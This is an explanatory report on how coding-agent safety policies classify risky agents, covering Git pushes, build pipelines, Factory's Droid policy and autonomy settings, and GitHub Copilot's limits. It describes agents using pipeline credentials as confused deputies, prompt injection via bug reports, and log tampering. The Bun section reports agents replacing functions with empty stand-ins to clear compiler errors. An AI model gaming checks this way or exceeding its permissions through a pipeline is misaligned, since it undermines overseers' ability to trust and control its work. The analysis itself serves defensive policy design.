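# How safety policies define high-risk coding agents: commits, production access and deployment

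## From an edited file to a live service: the steps a coding agent can take

A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it read, change and run code over many steps. Given a written request, such as a bug report, it can search a codebase, edit several files, run the program, read the error messages and try again. The main commercial versions arrived in 2025. According to Gradient Institute's *The massive change in how software is produced*, in February Anthropic released Claude Code, which could save and publish code changes largely on its own. In May GitHub, the largest platform for hosting code, gave its Copilot tool an agent that returns its work as a proposal for a person to review.

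Companies that build or sell coding agents have written safety policies stating which systems need extra safeguards, and legislators have started to write their own rules. Several of the company definitions are based on ordinary software operations, such as pushing commits, triggering builds and accessing production. These terms have fairly exact meanings, and the operations differ considerably in risk.

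Besides a model and tools, an agent has permissions. According to *AI Coding Agents*, AI Engineer's guide for developers, the model only proposes operations. Surrounding software, called the harness, carries out those that the settings permit and returns the results, and the model then chooses its next step. Whoever sets up the agent decides separately whether it may read files, edit them, run code, publish a proposal, merge it or release it. The same model with the same tools can therefore be harmless in one company and able to take down a live service in another, because the second company gave it credentials with more access.

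### One bug fix in a payments service

Suppose a payments service sometimes charges a customer twice. The customer's phone loses its connection, the app sends the request again, and the service treats the repeat as a new purchase. An engineer gives the bug report to a coding agent. There are eight steps between the agent's first edit and the customer's next purchase.

| Step | What changes | Who feels it | How to undo it |
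|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | Files in the agent's working copy | Nobody else, as long as the code does not run against real services | Discard the edit |
| Commit | A saved snapshot enters the local copy of the repository, the project's store of code and history | Nobody else | Amend or reset the commit |
| Push | The commit reaches the shared repository, usually on a side branch | Colleagues, and any automation that watches the repository | Add a second commit that reverses the first |
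| Pull request | A request to merge the branch opens | Reviewers | Close the request |
| Build | The build pipeline compiles the code and runs the tests | Anything the pipeline's credentials can reach | Cancel the run, then repair whatever it has already changed elsewhere |
| Merge | The fix joins the main branch | Every engineer who works from that branch | Reverse it with a new commit |
| Staging | A rehearsal copy of the service runs the fix | Testers | Reinstall the previous version |
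| Production | The live service runs the fix | Customers and shops | Reinstall the previous version, then correct the payments by hand |

The order of these steps varies. Many projects start a build when code is pushed, before anyone opens a pull request, and some automatically deploy every merge to production, so merging a change also releases it.

Even the first step is risky, because an agent that edits code normally runs it too. AI Engineer warns that tests and repository scripts can contact outside services with whatever credentials are available. If the working copy contains the live key for the card processor, a test of the double-charge bug could charge a real card before the agent commits anything.

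A commit in Git, the version-control system behind most modern projects, carries little risk. Git keeps the project's history on the local disk, so a programmer can commit offline and upload, or "push", the work later. Committing also makes work safer, because a committed edit is much harder to lose than an uncommitted one. In older, centralised systems, as O'Reilly's *Understanding Git* explains, committing a change also published it to colleagues immediately. A rule that lists commits among the dangerous actions fits those systems well, but it fits Git only if its drafters had in mind the push that usually follows a commit.

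The push also changes how the agent can undo a commit. Before the push, it can amend or drop the commit without anyone knowing. Afterwards, according to Packt's Git handbook, both methods rewrite history that other people may already have copied. The usual remedy is a revert, which, according to Git's manual, records "new commits to reverse the effect of some earlier commits". The earlier commits stay in the history. If the agent's first commit included the card processor's key by mistake, a revert removes the key from the current files but leaves it readable in the history, so the company has to cancel the key.

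### Why a push can do more than the agent can

A push can also start automated jobs, which GitHub calls workflows. A repository's owner can set a workflow to run on any of a long list of events, and GitHub's *Triggering a workflow* gives the push as a basic example. Once the owner adds one line to a settings file, every push starts the workflow, whether a person or a program made the push.

The job then runs with its own permissions. In a sample from GitHub's documentation, each push triggers a job that opens a new entry in the project's issue tracker, and the settings file gives the job permission to write there. GitHub fetches a new access token before each job begins, and the token expires when the job ends. The job can write to the issue tracker even if the agent that pushed the code cannot.

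An unwanted tracker entry is a nuisance, but a payments pipeline may well hold credentials that can do more harm, such as a key for publishing packages or for installing software in staging. A build runs the tests it receives on the pipeline's machine, with access to whatever that job can use. An agent with no deployment key could therefore write a test that uses the pipeline's key, out of malice or confusion, or because a stranger planted instructions in the bug report. Whether the test would succeed depends on the owner's settings, especially which branches start which jobs and which secrets each job receives.

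Security researchers have long called this pattern the confused deputy, in which a program misuses its authority on behalf of a caller who has less. Krti Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, argues that every agent acting for a chain of other parties is a potential confused deputy. In the payments example, the pipeline is the confused deputy and the agent is the caller.

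GitHub limits when one workflow can trigger another. In one of its examples, a job uses its own temporary token to add a label to an issue, and the workflows that normally run on a new label do not start. This limit does not stop the first job, which began with an ordinary push.

### What review and staging can miss

In the double-charge example, suppose the agent's fix compares the customer and the amount, and treats two identical payments within ten minutes as a single purchase. The agent also writes tests, which send the same payment twice and pass because only one charge results. AI Engineer describes this problem in general terms, saying that when an agent builds the same wrong assumption into the code and its tests, the tests confirm the mistake. The build succeeds. A reviewer who looks mainly for the double charge sees that it has gone and approves the merge. In staging, testers with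 fake cards try the dropped connection and find nothing wrong.

In production, customers buy a coffee and then another at the same price five minutes later, and the shop receives only one payment. Once somebody notices, the engineers can restore the old version in minutes, but this brings back the double charges and doesn't recover the missing payments. Somebody has to find those payments, decide whether to collect them, and explain the problem to the shops. Reversing a change's effects is a separate job from reversing its code, and it gets much harder at the last step, when the code goes live.

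### Able, allowed, checked

A rule might cover any agent that "can deploy to production without human intervention". That phrase combines three questions that have different answers and require different evidence.

One question is capability, meaning whether the model could write a working fix and operate the release tools if somebody gave it access. Developers find out by testing the model, and the answer holds until they change the model, its tools or the way they prompt it. Another question is permission, meaning whether this particular agent's credentials and settings allow a deployment. Somebody has to read the configuration to find out, because no benchmark can show it, and an administrator can change the configuration without changing the model. The remaining question is supervision, meaning who checks the work, at which step, and with how much time and information.

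A coding agent's capability, permissions and supervision can vary independently. A very capable model with read-only access to the payments code cannot deploy anything, unless it finds a forgotten key in a configuration file. A mediocre model with a production key is permitted to do everything and is more likely to break something by accident. Even where human review is required, a tired reviewer may approve whatever passes the tests.

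In AI policy, "capability" means an ability, but in computer security, as Tallam recounts, it has long meant a token that identifies a resource and grants the right to use it, which is close to what a policy writer would call a permission. A security engineer and a policy writer could therefore agree that "this agent lacks the capability to deploy" when the engineer means it lacks permission and the policy writer means it lacks the ability.

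The pipeline also makes permission harder to establish than it looks. The payments agent may have no right to deploy but still be allowed to push code to a branch that the pipeline deploys automatically. Tallam argues that existing access-control systems judge one request at a time and usually look only at the most recent caller, so they lose track of who started the chain. He proposes that authority should shrink at each handover, so that the last link has no more power than the first. He has tested the core of such a policy engine against its own design claims but has not yet evaluated a full system with live agents. For anyone classifying agents today, an agent's permissions include whatever it can cause other systems to do.

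### Two meanings of "frontier"

Many of these policies also use the word "frontier" as a label for an advanced system, which differs from its legal meaning. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from a research organisation that evaluates AI models, describes such policies as company protocols for state-of-the-art models. Factory's *Building AI for Safe and Responsible Autonomy* (2025), the policy of a firm that sells coding agents, reserves "frontier-level" for systems that significantly advance code generation, tool use or autonomy. In law, a frontier model is a class of model, usually identified by the computing power used to train it. A system that combines a modest model with a well-designed harness could therefore fit the company label but fall outside the legal class, while a very large model with no access to code could fall within the legal class without fitting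 the company label.

### One engineer and 64 agents

In the payments example, one agent makes one change. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the same steps at a much larger scale. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a widely used toolkit for running JavaScript programs, and in May 2026 he had agents translate its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust. He used about 50 automated workflows over 11 days, with up to 64 instances of Anthropic's Claude working at once. They produced 6,502 commits, 695 of them in the busiest hour. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, and the model was an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, so this is a company's account of its own product.

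The early problems arose at the most basic steps. The agents shared a working copy and were interfering with one another's edits. About two minutes into the main run, one agent set aside uncommitted work and another brought it back. A hard reset followed, which Git's manual gives as the command for discarding all uncommitted changes. Sumner had the workflow instruct the agents never to use those commands, but this did not change their permissions. Later, when Bun's heavier tests threatened to exhaust the machine, he decided he needed "stronger isolation than 'please'" and had the operating system enforce limits on memory and processing. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

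For each piece of work, one instance of Claude wrote the code and at least two others, which saw only the changes, looked for reasons it was wrong. Sumner watched the workflows, compared samples of the output with the original, and changed the instructions when he saw a recurring fault. For example, when the agents removed compiler errors by replacing functions with empty stand-ins, he gave the reviewing agents a new rule for rejecting workarounds. Bun's existing test suite, with about a million checks, then ran in the build pipeline on six platforms. Once everything passed, Sumner confirmed that the tests had run, tried some commands himself, and merged the code.

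If a rule had required human approval for every commit, Sumner would have had to make a decision about every two and a half minutes, day and night, for 11 days. Under a rule requiring approval only at the merge, he would have made one decision, on a change that added more than a million lines. It is hard to call either code review in the usual sense. Sumner mostly supervised the process that wrote and checked the code, and he reports 19 known regressions that it missed, all since fixed.

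He also said that merging "isn't a versioned release". The merge came on 14 May. Claude Code, which runs on Bun, switched to the Rust version in its 17 June release. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found supporting evidence in July, when his own installation reported a Bun version that had not yet been officially released. Bun (2026) announced that version, 1.4, on 20 August. By then the translated code had been running on Claude Code users' machines for two months, so a safeguard timed to Bun's official release would have come too late for them.

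## Factory's 2025 policy and its definition of a frontier-level system

Factory is a San Francisco company that sells coding agents to large businesses. Matan Grinberg and Eno Reyes founded it in 2023. It raised $200 million in September 2026, according to CNA's *AI coding agent startup Factory triples valuation to $5 billion*. Its agent, Droid, is a harness that customers can run with models from several developers. Factory has little control over how those developers train their models, but much more over the tools, credentials and checks around them.

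On 4 March 2025 Factory published its Safe Autonomy Readiness Policy, which describes which systems need extra safeguards and what those safeguards are. The policy is under a thousand words long and is closer to a statement of approach than a rulebook. But its definition of a frontier-level system names concrete software operations, so readers can work out which agents it covers.

Factory promised to revisit the policy regularly but does not appear to have replaced it. In July 2026, Factory's website index still listed the policy under its original title, with no successor. Small edits are harder to rule out because the policy has no version number or list of changes.

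### Three layers

Factory lists three abilities that bring a system under its policy: writing or modifying substantial amounts of code autonomously, accessing or managing production codebases, and deploying changes across multiple environments.

Factory calls a covered system "frontier-level" if it "significantly advances current capabilities" in code generation, tool use or degree of autonomy, and says that such systems need additional risk evaluation and safeguards.

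The innermost layer is a list of powers that make a frontier-level system more worrying. Some are software operations, namely pushing commits independently, modifying system logs, or triggering builds without human intervention. Others give access to internal secrets, regulated user data or critical infrastructure. The rest are what Factory calls expanded agency, where the system acts over a long period without immediate oversight or overrides its own boundaries.

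Factory's policy reserves its additional safeguards for frontier-level systems, "particularly" when they have these powers. Pushes and builds therefore increase the risk of a system already in the class, but they don't make a system frontier-level. An agent could push a thousand commits a day and stay outside the class if agents had been doing so for a while.

The choice of operations is mostly sensible. Factory wrote "push commits", which excludes harmless local commits, and it included builds, where an agent can use the pipeline's credentials. System logs are presumably on the list because engineers use them to find out what an agent did, and an agent that can alter them can hide a mistake or accidentally destroy the evidence of one. Oddly, the list omits deployment to production, which appears only in the outermost layer, as one of the abilities that bring a system under the policy.

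### "And" or "or"

The three coverage conditions stand in a numbered list with no connecting word. If a system has to meet all of them, the policy covers only agents that can already deploy. If one is enough, it covers nearly everything Factory makes, because reading a production codebase counts as accessing it. (A production codebase is the repository behind a live service. An agent can read or edit it without touching the service itself.)

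The wider reading is more likely. Near the top of the policy, Factory says the policy applies to any of its AI systems that can manage "code, system operations, or privileged data", with an explicit "or". Under the narrow reading, every covered system could also deploy across environments, so there would be little point in listing the ability to push a commit as an aggravating power. Even so, the two statements of scope don't match. A support assistant that could update customers' private records but had no access to code would fall under the broad statement but meet none of the three conditions.

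The word "can" is a bigger problem than the missing "or", because it could mean capability or permission. If it means capability, Factory could classify the product once, before release, by what it would be able to do with full access. If it means permission, Factory would have to classify each installation separately by inspecting the customer's configuration. Most of the safeguards come before release, which suggests capability. But the phrase "without human intervention" suggests permission, since the customer largely decides whether a human intervenes.

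The definition also has smaller gaps. It sets no number for "substantial amounts of code". Taken literally, "multiple environments" leaves out an agent that can deploy only to production, even though skipping staging is more dangerous. Factory also joins the groups of aggravating powers with "and", which would mean that extra care begins only when one system has powers from every group, though Factory surely didn't intend that.

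### Significant compared with what?

The frontier-level test depends on "current capabilities", but Factory doesn't say whose. If Droid gained an ability that a competitor's agent already had, it would be a significant advance over Factory's previous systems but not over the industry's. Factory's own systems are probably the better baseline for safety, because its staff would have no experience of running an agent with the new ability.

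Both possible baselines change over time. Suppose each release of an agent completes 5% more tasks without help than the one before. Few people would call 5% a significant advance, so no single release would qualify as frontier-level, yet after ten such releases the agent would complete 63% more tasks than the original. An agent that improved suddenly would qualify. An identical agent released a year later might not, because its abilities would be ordinary by then, even though its credentials would let it do just as much damage.

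Factory's own engineering illustrates how gradual the change can be. Factory's *Signals* (2026), published in January, describes a system in which language models search thousands of user sessions a day for signs of struggle, such as a user asking for the same thing three times in a row. When a pattern becomes common enough, the system opens a ticket. Droid assigns the ticket to itself, writes a fix, opens a pull request and reviews it, and a person approves the merge. Factory reports that the loop resolves 73% of issues automatically, with an average time to fix of under four hours, and says it is adding more automation every month.

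There is a good case for calling this system frontier-level, because nobody chooses the task, Droid is changing the product that Factory's customers use, and Factory describes the arrangement as recursive self-improvement. But people still approve the merges, and no single month's addition is necessarily significant. Factory's account of the system doesn't include a classification.

In his 2026 talk *Recursively Self-Improving Agents as Autonomous Software Engineering*, Abhay Singhal said Droid shipped its own fixes into Factory's codebase every day. By October, Factory's *Droid 1.0* (2026) presented a similar process as the normal way of improving the product. Agents study failures on benchmarks and in user sessions, propose changes and test them, and engineers decide what ships. An agent released now seems unlikely to count as a significant advance merely for doing the same.

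An agent can also become more autonomous without any change to the agent itself. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) argues that the risk of people losing control of AI systems comes partly from the organisations that use them. Practice drifts from written policy, reviewers trust automated output too readily, monitoring has gaps, and oversight gradually weakens. Suppose the person who approves Droid's fixes reads every line at first but only the summary after six months. Droid then has more freedom in practice, although Factory has released nothing new to classify.

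Factory decides by judgment whether Droid is frontier-level, without a set test or score. It does use scores to assess customers' repositories. In a white paper on its Autonomy Maturity Model, Factory grades them by signals that are either present or absent, with "no partial credit and no subjective judgment". These signals include unit tests that finish in under two minutes, functions shorter than 50 lines, and branch protection, which restricts who can change important branches and how. Each signal is worth from 1 to 16 points, and a repository needs 36 points before Factory considers it ready for production-grade autonomous work. Such properties are much easier to measure than how dangerous an agent is.

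### Reasons for leaving it loose

Benchmark scores for coding agents go out of date quickly. Factory's website index lists an announcement that Droid had set a record of 58.75% on Terminal-Bench, which tests how well agents work through a computer's command line. In October 2026 Factory reported scores of 57.6% and 65.2% with two newer models, but these can't be compared with the old record because they come from a later version of the test, Terminal-Bench 4. If Factory had written a Terminal-Bench score into its policy, it would have had to revise the policy or keep running an obsolete test. Magic, another company that builds AI for coding, did tie its safety policy to a benchmark score.

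A fixed threshold also covers more systems every year. If Factory had set its threshold in March 2025 at an agent that could work alone for an hour, that threshold would now cover most of what the company sells, since its October announcement describes agents that work for hours or days. People who have to review every release may stop reviewing any of them carefully. A relative threshold focuses their attention on new systems, whose failures nobody has seen yet.

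The wording also lets Factory judge the whole system, including the harness. In Droid 1.0, the model can write a short program that makes hundreds of tool calls in a single model request, whereas previously it would have requested a few at a time. The program runs in a sandbox with no file, network or system access of its own. This changes tool use considerably and could happen without any change to the model, so a threshold based on the model alone would not capture it.

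These are good arguments for having a relative test, but weaker ones for making it the main trigger for the extra safeguards, because a production key is dangerous whether or not the agent holding it is novel. Factory could instead have applied the extra safeguards to any agent able to push code, start builds or reach secrets, and required a further review for a significant advance. That would put nearly every version of Droid under the heavier rules, which may be why Factory didn't do it.

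### Four agents

Four agents that might work on the payments service show what the definition does in practice.

| Agent | Covered if one condition is enough? | Covered only if all three hold? | Listed powers it has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete, which suggests the next lines as a programmer types | Yes, if it reads the production codebase | No | None |
| An agent that writes a fix and commits it locally | Yes | No | None, unless the working copy contains secrets |
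| An agent that pushes its fix and starts builds | Yes | Only if its pushes lead to deployment in more than one environment | Pushes and builds |
| An agent that deploys its fix to production | Yes | Yes, if it also deploys elsewhere, such as to staging | Usually pushes and builds, perhaps secrets and critical infrastructure |

These descriptions are not enough to determine whether an agent is frontier-level. The agent that pushes code and starts builds might have qualified in March 2025 because of its autonomy. By late 2026 such agents are common, so it probably wouldn't qualify, even if it had the same credentials and its pipeline could reach the same payments data. The agent that deploys to production might be an old model with a simple script and a powerful key, which would not advance the state of the art.

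An autocomplete tool, on the other hand, could get the label if its model wrote far better code than any before it, even though the tool couldn't do anything with that code until a programmer accepted the suggestion. Applied mechanically, the definition could therefore lead to extra scrutiny for an autocomplete tool but not for an agent that can take down the payments service by itself.

Factory's staff would presumably apply the definition sensibly. The Safety Review, the internal body that reviews frontier-level systems, also evaluates "major AI updates", whether or not the system is labeled frontier-level. Letting Droid deploy to production for the first time would probably count as a major update. But Factory doesn't define "major" either, and a customer who later gives an existing agent a production key hasn't updated Factory's product.

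### What the label brings

Factory's general approach to risk is to identify what could go wrong, test for it with methods such as red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave), add technical limits or human approvals, and keep monitoring. For frontier-level systems, Factory adds the Safety Review and more rigorous auditing and mitigation, but it doesn't specify what the auditing and mitigation consist of.

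The Safety Review is supposed to make sure that Factory addresses any high-risk concerns "before deployment". Here deployment means Factory releasing a system to its customers, whereas in the coverage conditions it means an agent releasing code. Factory doesn't say who carries out the review, what evidence they need or whether they can refuse a release.

Factory's other commitments apply whether or not a system is labeled frontier-level. Factory tests each new feature internally on a limited scale before releasing it more widely. After a breach or incident, it promises an immediate shutdown or rollback, and to promptly explain the causes and remedies to those affected. A rollback restores the code but doesn't recover the missing payments in the double-charge example.

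According to Factory's *The Droid Wars* (2025), an employee noticed odd patterns in the company's model costs on the evening of 11 October 2025. More than 20,000 organisations created over three days were sending requests that lacked the usual traces of the Droid software. Factory concluded that a large operation based in China was using automated sign-ups to collect free trials from several AI companies and resell the access. The attackers used coding agents to write much of their infrastructure and to adapt it when Factory blocked them.

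Factory kept its service running and disabled the fraudulent accounts, except for a few that it left open to watch how the attackers behaved. This was more selective than the shutdown or rollback in its policy, and probably better for its customers. By Factory's own figures, fraudulent use fell by about 95%. The company also says it shared technical details with security and regulatory bodies. It published its account on 20 November, with a fairly full description of the weaknesses the attackers had used, in keeping with the policy's promise of transparency.

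Factory's defense against the attack is a harder case for the policy. Two employees connected Droid to live logs and had it build software to detect and automatically block fraudulent accounts. The system went live within hours. Droid's code could cut off paying customers, and support staff did have to restore access for some legitimate users it had flagged by mistake, though Factory describes the error rate as close to zero. Factory promises in the policy to do limited internal testing of each new feature, with no exception for emergencies. In its account of the attack, Factory doesn't mention the Safety Review or say who approved the system. A few hours of testing may well be the right amount during an attack, but the policy should specify who can make that decision.

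### Five threats and their mitigations

Alongside the definition, Factory lists five threats that it deals with in daily practice.

| Threat | What could happen | Mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Data exfiltration | The system accidentally exposes secrets, sensitive logs or internal data | Pattern detection, network isolation, content filtering |
| Destructive actions | The system makes an irreversible change, such as deleting files or wiping logs | Sandboxes, human confirmation for high-risk actions, prevention of "one-way" actions |
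| Security exploits | The system finds or writes an exploit that leads to malicious code | Strict behavioural boundaries, filters on user requests |
| Execution misuse | Somebody injects code or runs unauthorised scripts | Isolated environments, limited privileges, close monitoring |
| Deployment context drift | The system evolves and gets around its intended limits | Behavioural boundaries, full logging, anomaly detection |

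Whether an action is one-way is arguably a better guide to risk than the frontier-level label, because it depends on the action and doesn't shift as models improve. A local commit can be undone, but pushing a card processor's key to a shared repository is effectively one-way, because somebody may copy the key before it is removed. Deleting payment records without a backup is one-way for any agent, even one with an ordinary model. Factory uses the idea only to mitigate one threat, though it could have served as a test for the whole policy.

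Factory has built some of these mitigations into its product. To address data exfiltration, Droid Shield scans each line of a commit for text that looks like a password or key and blocks the commit if it finds any. According to Factory's *Droid Shield* documentation, the scanner checks a suspicious string's format, how random it is, and the context around it, such as the name of the variable that holds it. A newer version, which Factory was offering to selected customers in July 2026, adds two trained models to correct the fixed rules' mistakes.

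Factory's Octavian Sima (2026) writes in *Droid Shield 2.0* that the newer version is needed because Droids commit code autonomously "at a volume that no human reviewer can completely monitor". This affects the whole policy, which relies on human confirmation as one of its main protections against destructive actions. Confirmation can still work for rare and serious actions, where somebody has time to think, but not as the general safeguard for everything Droid commits.

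Other product features correspond to execution misuse. According to Factory's *Security-First Design*, tools that fetch web pages need approval by default, Droid checks its input for injected commands, and each conversation has a separate context.

Deployment context drift is the threat on the list closest to misalignment, in which a model pursues aims or uses means that its developers and users did not intend. The name is confusing because the threat has little to do with deploying code. Two of its mitigations, logging and anomaly detection, depend on records that the agent cannot alter. Factory keeps some of these records itself, including sign-ins and changes to settings, while Droid sends other activity data to the customer's systems. Keeping copies out of the agent's reach makes tampering much harder, which gives some justification for the policy's concern about agents that modify logs.

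Prompt injection is missing from the list. An attacker who plants instructions in a bug report could cause several of the listed harms, but Factory describes data exposure and exploits mainly as things an agent does inadvertently. Factory has since announced a partnership with the security company Palo Alto Networks that covers prompt injection. The resale of free trials doesn't fit any of the five categories either. The policy's opening mentions deliberate misuse by malicious actors, but the attackers in that case wanted cheap access to models and didn't need Droid to push or deploy anything.

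### No halting condition and no outside check

Factory doesn't name any finding that would make it stop developing a system or refuse to release it. The Safety Review has to ensure that high-risk concerns are "addressed", but a company can address a concern by adding a warning or by cancelling the product. METR, which introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023, says the purpose of such a policy is to keep risk at an acceptable level. Factory's policy doesn't set that level, so a reviewer who thought a new version of Droid was too dangerous would have nothing in the policy to cite.

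The policy doesn't provide for anyone outside Factory to check the classification either. However, Factory's *Security Attachment (Archived)* (2026), the version of its customer security terms dated 17 August, commits the company to yearly independent assessments against three standards and to yearly penetration tests, in which outside specialists try to break into its systems. Two of the standards, SOC 2 and ISO 27001, cover information security in general. The third is ISO 42001, which Factory's *Industry-grade security and compliance* describes as a standard for building, running and maintaining AI systems, so it comes closest to the subject of the readiness policy.

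These audits are useful, and the attachment has more force than a policy on a website because it is part of Factory's contract with its customers. But it mostly concerns protecting customer data and Factory's own platform. Its list of internal policies includes secure development, risk management and incident response, but not the readiness policy. It also commits Factory to testing and approving material changes to systems that handle customer data, which might cover some of the same releases as the Safety Review. It doesn't require an auditor to decide whether a version of Droid is frontier-level or to check that the Safety Review took place.

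## Permission settings in Factory's Droid and GitHub's Copilot agent

Factory's policy leaves much of the decision about pushes and deployments to customers, who can change Droid's settings. These settings are part of Droid's software and mostly determine when it has to stop and ask. GitHub, unlike Factory, also runs the servers that hold the code, so it can refuse its Copilot agent's pushes and merges there. Both companies say they care about whether somebody can undo an action, but they treat pushes very differently.

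### Droid's four levels

According to Factory's settings guide, *Autonomy Level*, as of September 2026, every command Droid might run has a risk rating of low, medium or high. Droid runs a command without asking if its rating is no higher than the session's autonomy level. Otherwise, Droid waits for a person's approval.

| Level | What Droid can do without asking | Factory's examples | In the double-charge fix |
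|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Read files and run commands that the customer has put on an allowlist | Listing a directory, `git status` | Read the code and suggest a cause |
| Low | Edit files and run low-risk commands | Creating a file, searching, showing logs | Write the fix |
| Medium | Make reversible changes to the workspace | Installing packages, `git commit`, moving files, build tools | Run the tests, build the service locally and commit |
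| High | Take high-risk actions, unless a safety check intervenes | `git push`, database migrations, custom scripts | Push the fix, change the payments database, deploy |

(A migration changes the structure of a database, for example by splitting one table of payments into two.)

The levels determine when Droid needs confirmation, but they don't change what it can access. At Low, Droid can still propose a push, and the engineer can approve it on the spot if Droid's login has push rights. Setting the level to High doesn't give Droid a production key it lacks.

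Droid also has a version for scripts and build pipelines, where nobody is present to answer questions. According to Factory's *Droid Exec (Headless)*, this version starts in read-only mode, and whoever writes the script chooses any higher level in advance. If Droid tries to exceed that level, it stops with an error. Factory recommends Low for most such jobs, with fixed steps in the script handling the commit and push. This makes the push predictable, but the script pushes whatever Droid wrote, so code written by an agent at Low can reach the shared repository without anyone looking at it.

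### Grading commands by whether they can be undone

Factory rates commands Medium because their side effects are "typically harmless and straightforward to recover from". High is for commands that could permanently lose data, change production systems or have security implications, such as running a downloaded script or reading a password. Most of the security cases also involve effects that are hard to reverse. For example, nobody can undo a password leak.

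This ordering suits Git well, and it makes explicit the distinction between local commits and pushes that Factory's policy only implied.

The grading is less reliable for some other commands. The Medium examples include `mv` and `cp`, which can overwrite an existing file, and `git checkout`, which can discard uncommitted edits. This is a small nuisance if the file is in the repository's history, but uncommitted work may be lost permanently, as happened when the agents translating Bun shared a working copy.

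Factory also puts the build command, `npm run build`, at Medium. This command runs whatever the project's settings file lists under "build", and Droid can edit that file at Low. If that entry called the payments service's deployment script, a Medium session might deploy the service without a confirmation, unless a sandbox or another of Droid's checks stopped it. Running tests is also at Medium, and tests can use any live keys they can reach.

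Factory could reduce these risks by rating builds High, but then Droid would have to ask for approval before almost every useful step. An action's name, such as "build" or "push", is a fairly crude guide to its effects. A push to a side branch that triggers no automation is easy to undo, but Droid gives it the same rating as a push to the branch that customers depend on.

### Lists, maximums and "always allow"

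Customers can override the risk ratings for particular commands. Droid treats any command on the allowlist as low-risk and runs it without approval, even at Off, its most restricted setting. If a team allowlisted `git push`, Droid could push code at that setting.

The denylist takes precedence over the allowlist, and a command on it needs approval even at High. Factory's built-in denylist covers commands that wipe files, format disks, shut down the machine or do similar damage. It doesn't include company-specific release scripts, so the payments team would have to add its own.

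Droid can still run a denylisted command if the user approves it. It refuses commands on a newer blocklist at every autonomy level, even when started with the flag that skips permission checks. Factory says Droid identifies the program that would actually run before checking it against the list, so wrapping a command in another shell doesn't bypass the block. The May 2026 edition of Factory's *Autonomy Level* describes only the other two lists, so Factory seems to have added the blocklist over the summer.

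One of the approval options has a wider effect than its name suggests. Suppose the engineer is working at Low and Droid asks to push the double-charge fix. The engineer chooses "always allow", thinking of pushes. Droid then raises the whole session to the level that the push required, which is High, so it can also run a database migration or a custom script without asking. The engineer has answered a question about one command and changed the rule for hundreds. (Sandbox prompts work differently. There, "always allow" covers only the path or internet domain in question.)

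An organisation can limit this by setting a maximum level. If the maximum is Medium, High disappears from the command-line tool, and neither project nor individual settings can raise the maximum. Administrators can also choose the level at which new sessions start. Judging by Factory's description of approvals, Droid can apparently still push under a Medium maximum, but a person has to approve each push, normally the engineer who gave Droid the task. To prevent all pushes, a company needs to use the blocklist or give Droid credentials that can't push.

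### Why Missions need High

Missions are Factory's mode for long jobs in which Droid coordinates other agents. They require the High setting or the unsafe flag, which skips the checks. Factory doesn't explain why in its settings guide, but it groups Missions with pushes, deployments and "other orchestration" as work suited to High.

Missions probably require High so that a job running overnight doesn't stop to ask about a package and wait until morning for an answer. Subagents may have been another reason, since in May 2026 Droid requested High for every subagent it launched during normal work. By September, subagents inherited the level of the session that started them by default, and the organisation's maximum applied to them too. Missions still required High after that change, so subagents can't be the whole explanation.

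The requirement makes it awkward to give Droid a long but low-risk job. A team might want Droid to spend a night adding tests to the payments code, committing locally and changing nothing else. To run this as a Mission, the team must also permit unconfirmed pushes and migrations, then block them with the lists or narrower credentials. Factory lets administrators restrict who can start a Mission, which helps with misuse but doesn't make low-risk Missions easier to set up.

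Droid's High setting overlaps a good deal with the aggravating powers in Factory's 2025 policy. Pushes, access to secrets and changes to production all need High, and Missions resemble the long periods without oversight described in the policy. Builds are the main exception, because the policy lists triggering them without a human as a concern, but Droid can run a local build at Medium. The policy may be referring to builds in a shared pipeline, which usually follow a push and so need High. The settings don't rate modifying logs separately, though editing an ordinary file inside the project needs only Low.

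The policy and Droid differ more in the consequences they attach to these powers than in the powers they list. Under the policy, the powers matter mainly in frontier-level systems. Droid's levels apply in the same way to any model a customer connects, old or new. Switching to High doesn't trigger further evaluation by Factory, and a user can do it with a keyboard shortcut if the organisation allows it.

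### What Copilot can do by default

GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, called Copilot coding agent until spring 2026, works in a temporary environment on a remote machine. Business customers can use it only after an administrator enables it, while individual paying subscribers have it from the start.

Copilot can push without asking permission each time, but GitHub restricts which branch it can push to. For a new task, it can push only to a new branch whose name begins with `copilot/`. If somebody mentions it in a comment on an existing pull request, it can push only to that pull request's branch. It can't run Git commands directly, and GitHub says it can't push to the default branch, which is normally the main one.

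The push also doesn't start the repository's workflows. GitHub treats Copilot like an outside contributor to an open-source project, so a person with write access must first click "Approve and run workflows". If Copilot wrote a test that used the pipeline's deployment key, the test wouldn't run until somebody had a chance to read it. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* asks that person to check changes to the workflow files especially carefully, since those files determine what the pipeline will run.

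These rules do not require a second person at this point. The engineer who assigned the bug can press the button without reading anything.

Copilot also can't approve a pull request or mark its own as ready for review. GitHub says a human has to review and merge Copilot's pull requests. It gives some of these restrictions as examples of a general principle that its agents shouldn't be able to start an irreversible change without a human involved. That principle is close to Factory's rule, but the companies treat pushes differently because Copilot pushes to a side branch, which doesn't start any workflows by default, while Droid might be pushing to any branch its user can access, with workflows that start immediately.

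### How GitHub loosened the limits in 2026

In March 2026 GitHub began letting repository administrators turn off the workflow approval step, so that workflows run as soon as Copilot pushes. GitHub explained in *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) that waiting for a person to approve them delayed test results. Approval is still required by default, and GitHub warns on the settings page that unreviewed code may gain write access to the repository or reach its secrets. Turning approval off restores the confused-deputy problem, in which the agent can use the pipeline to do things it couldn't do alone.

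The same month, GitHub let administrators turn off some of the automatic checks that Copilot runs on its own code. GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent’s validation tools* (2026) gives the example of a security scan that takes too long. This is a smaller change, because a team can run equivalent scans in its pipeline.

One of the March changes altered a default. In October 2025, when a user asked Copilot to improve an existing pull request, it opened a second pull request on top of the first. The original stayed unchanged until the user merged the new one into it (GitHub, 2025). Copilot now pushes directly to the original pull request's branch unless the user asks for a separate pull request (GitHub, *Ask @copilot to make changes to a pull request*, 2026). This removes one checkpoint but leaves the main branch as well protected as before. When Copilot first came out, it couldn't push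 to the original branch because GitHub only let it push to branches whose names began with `copilot/`.

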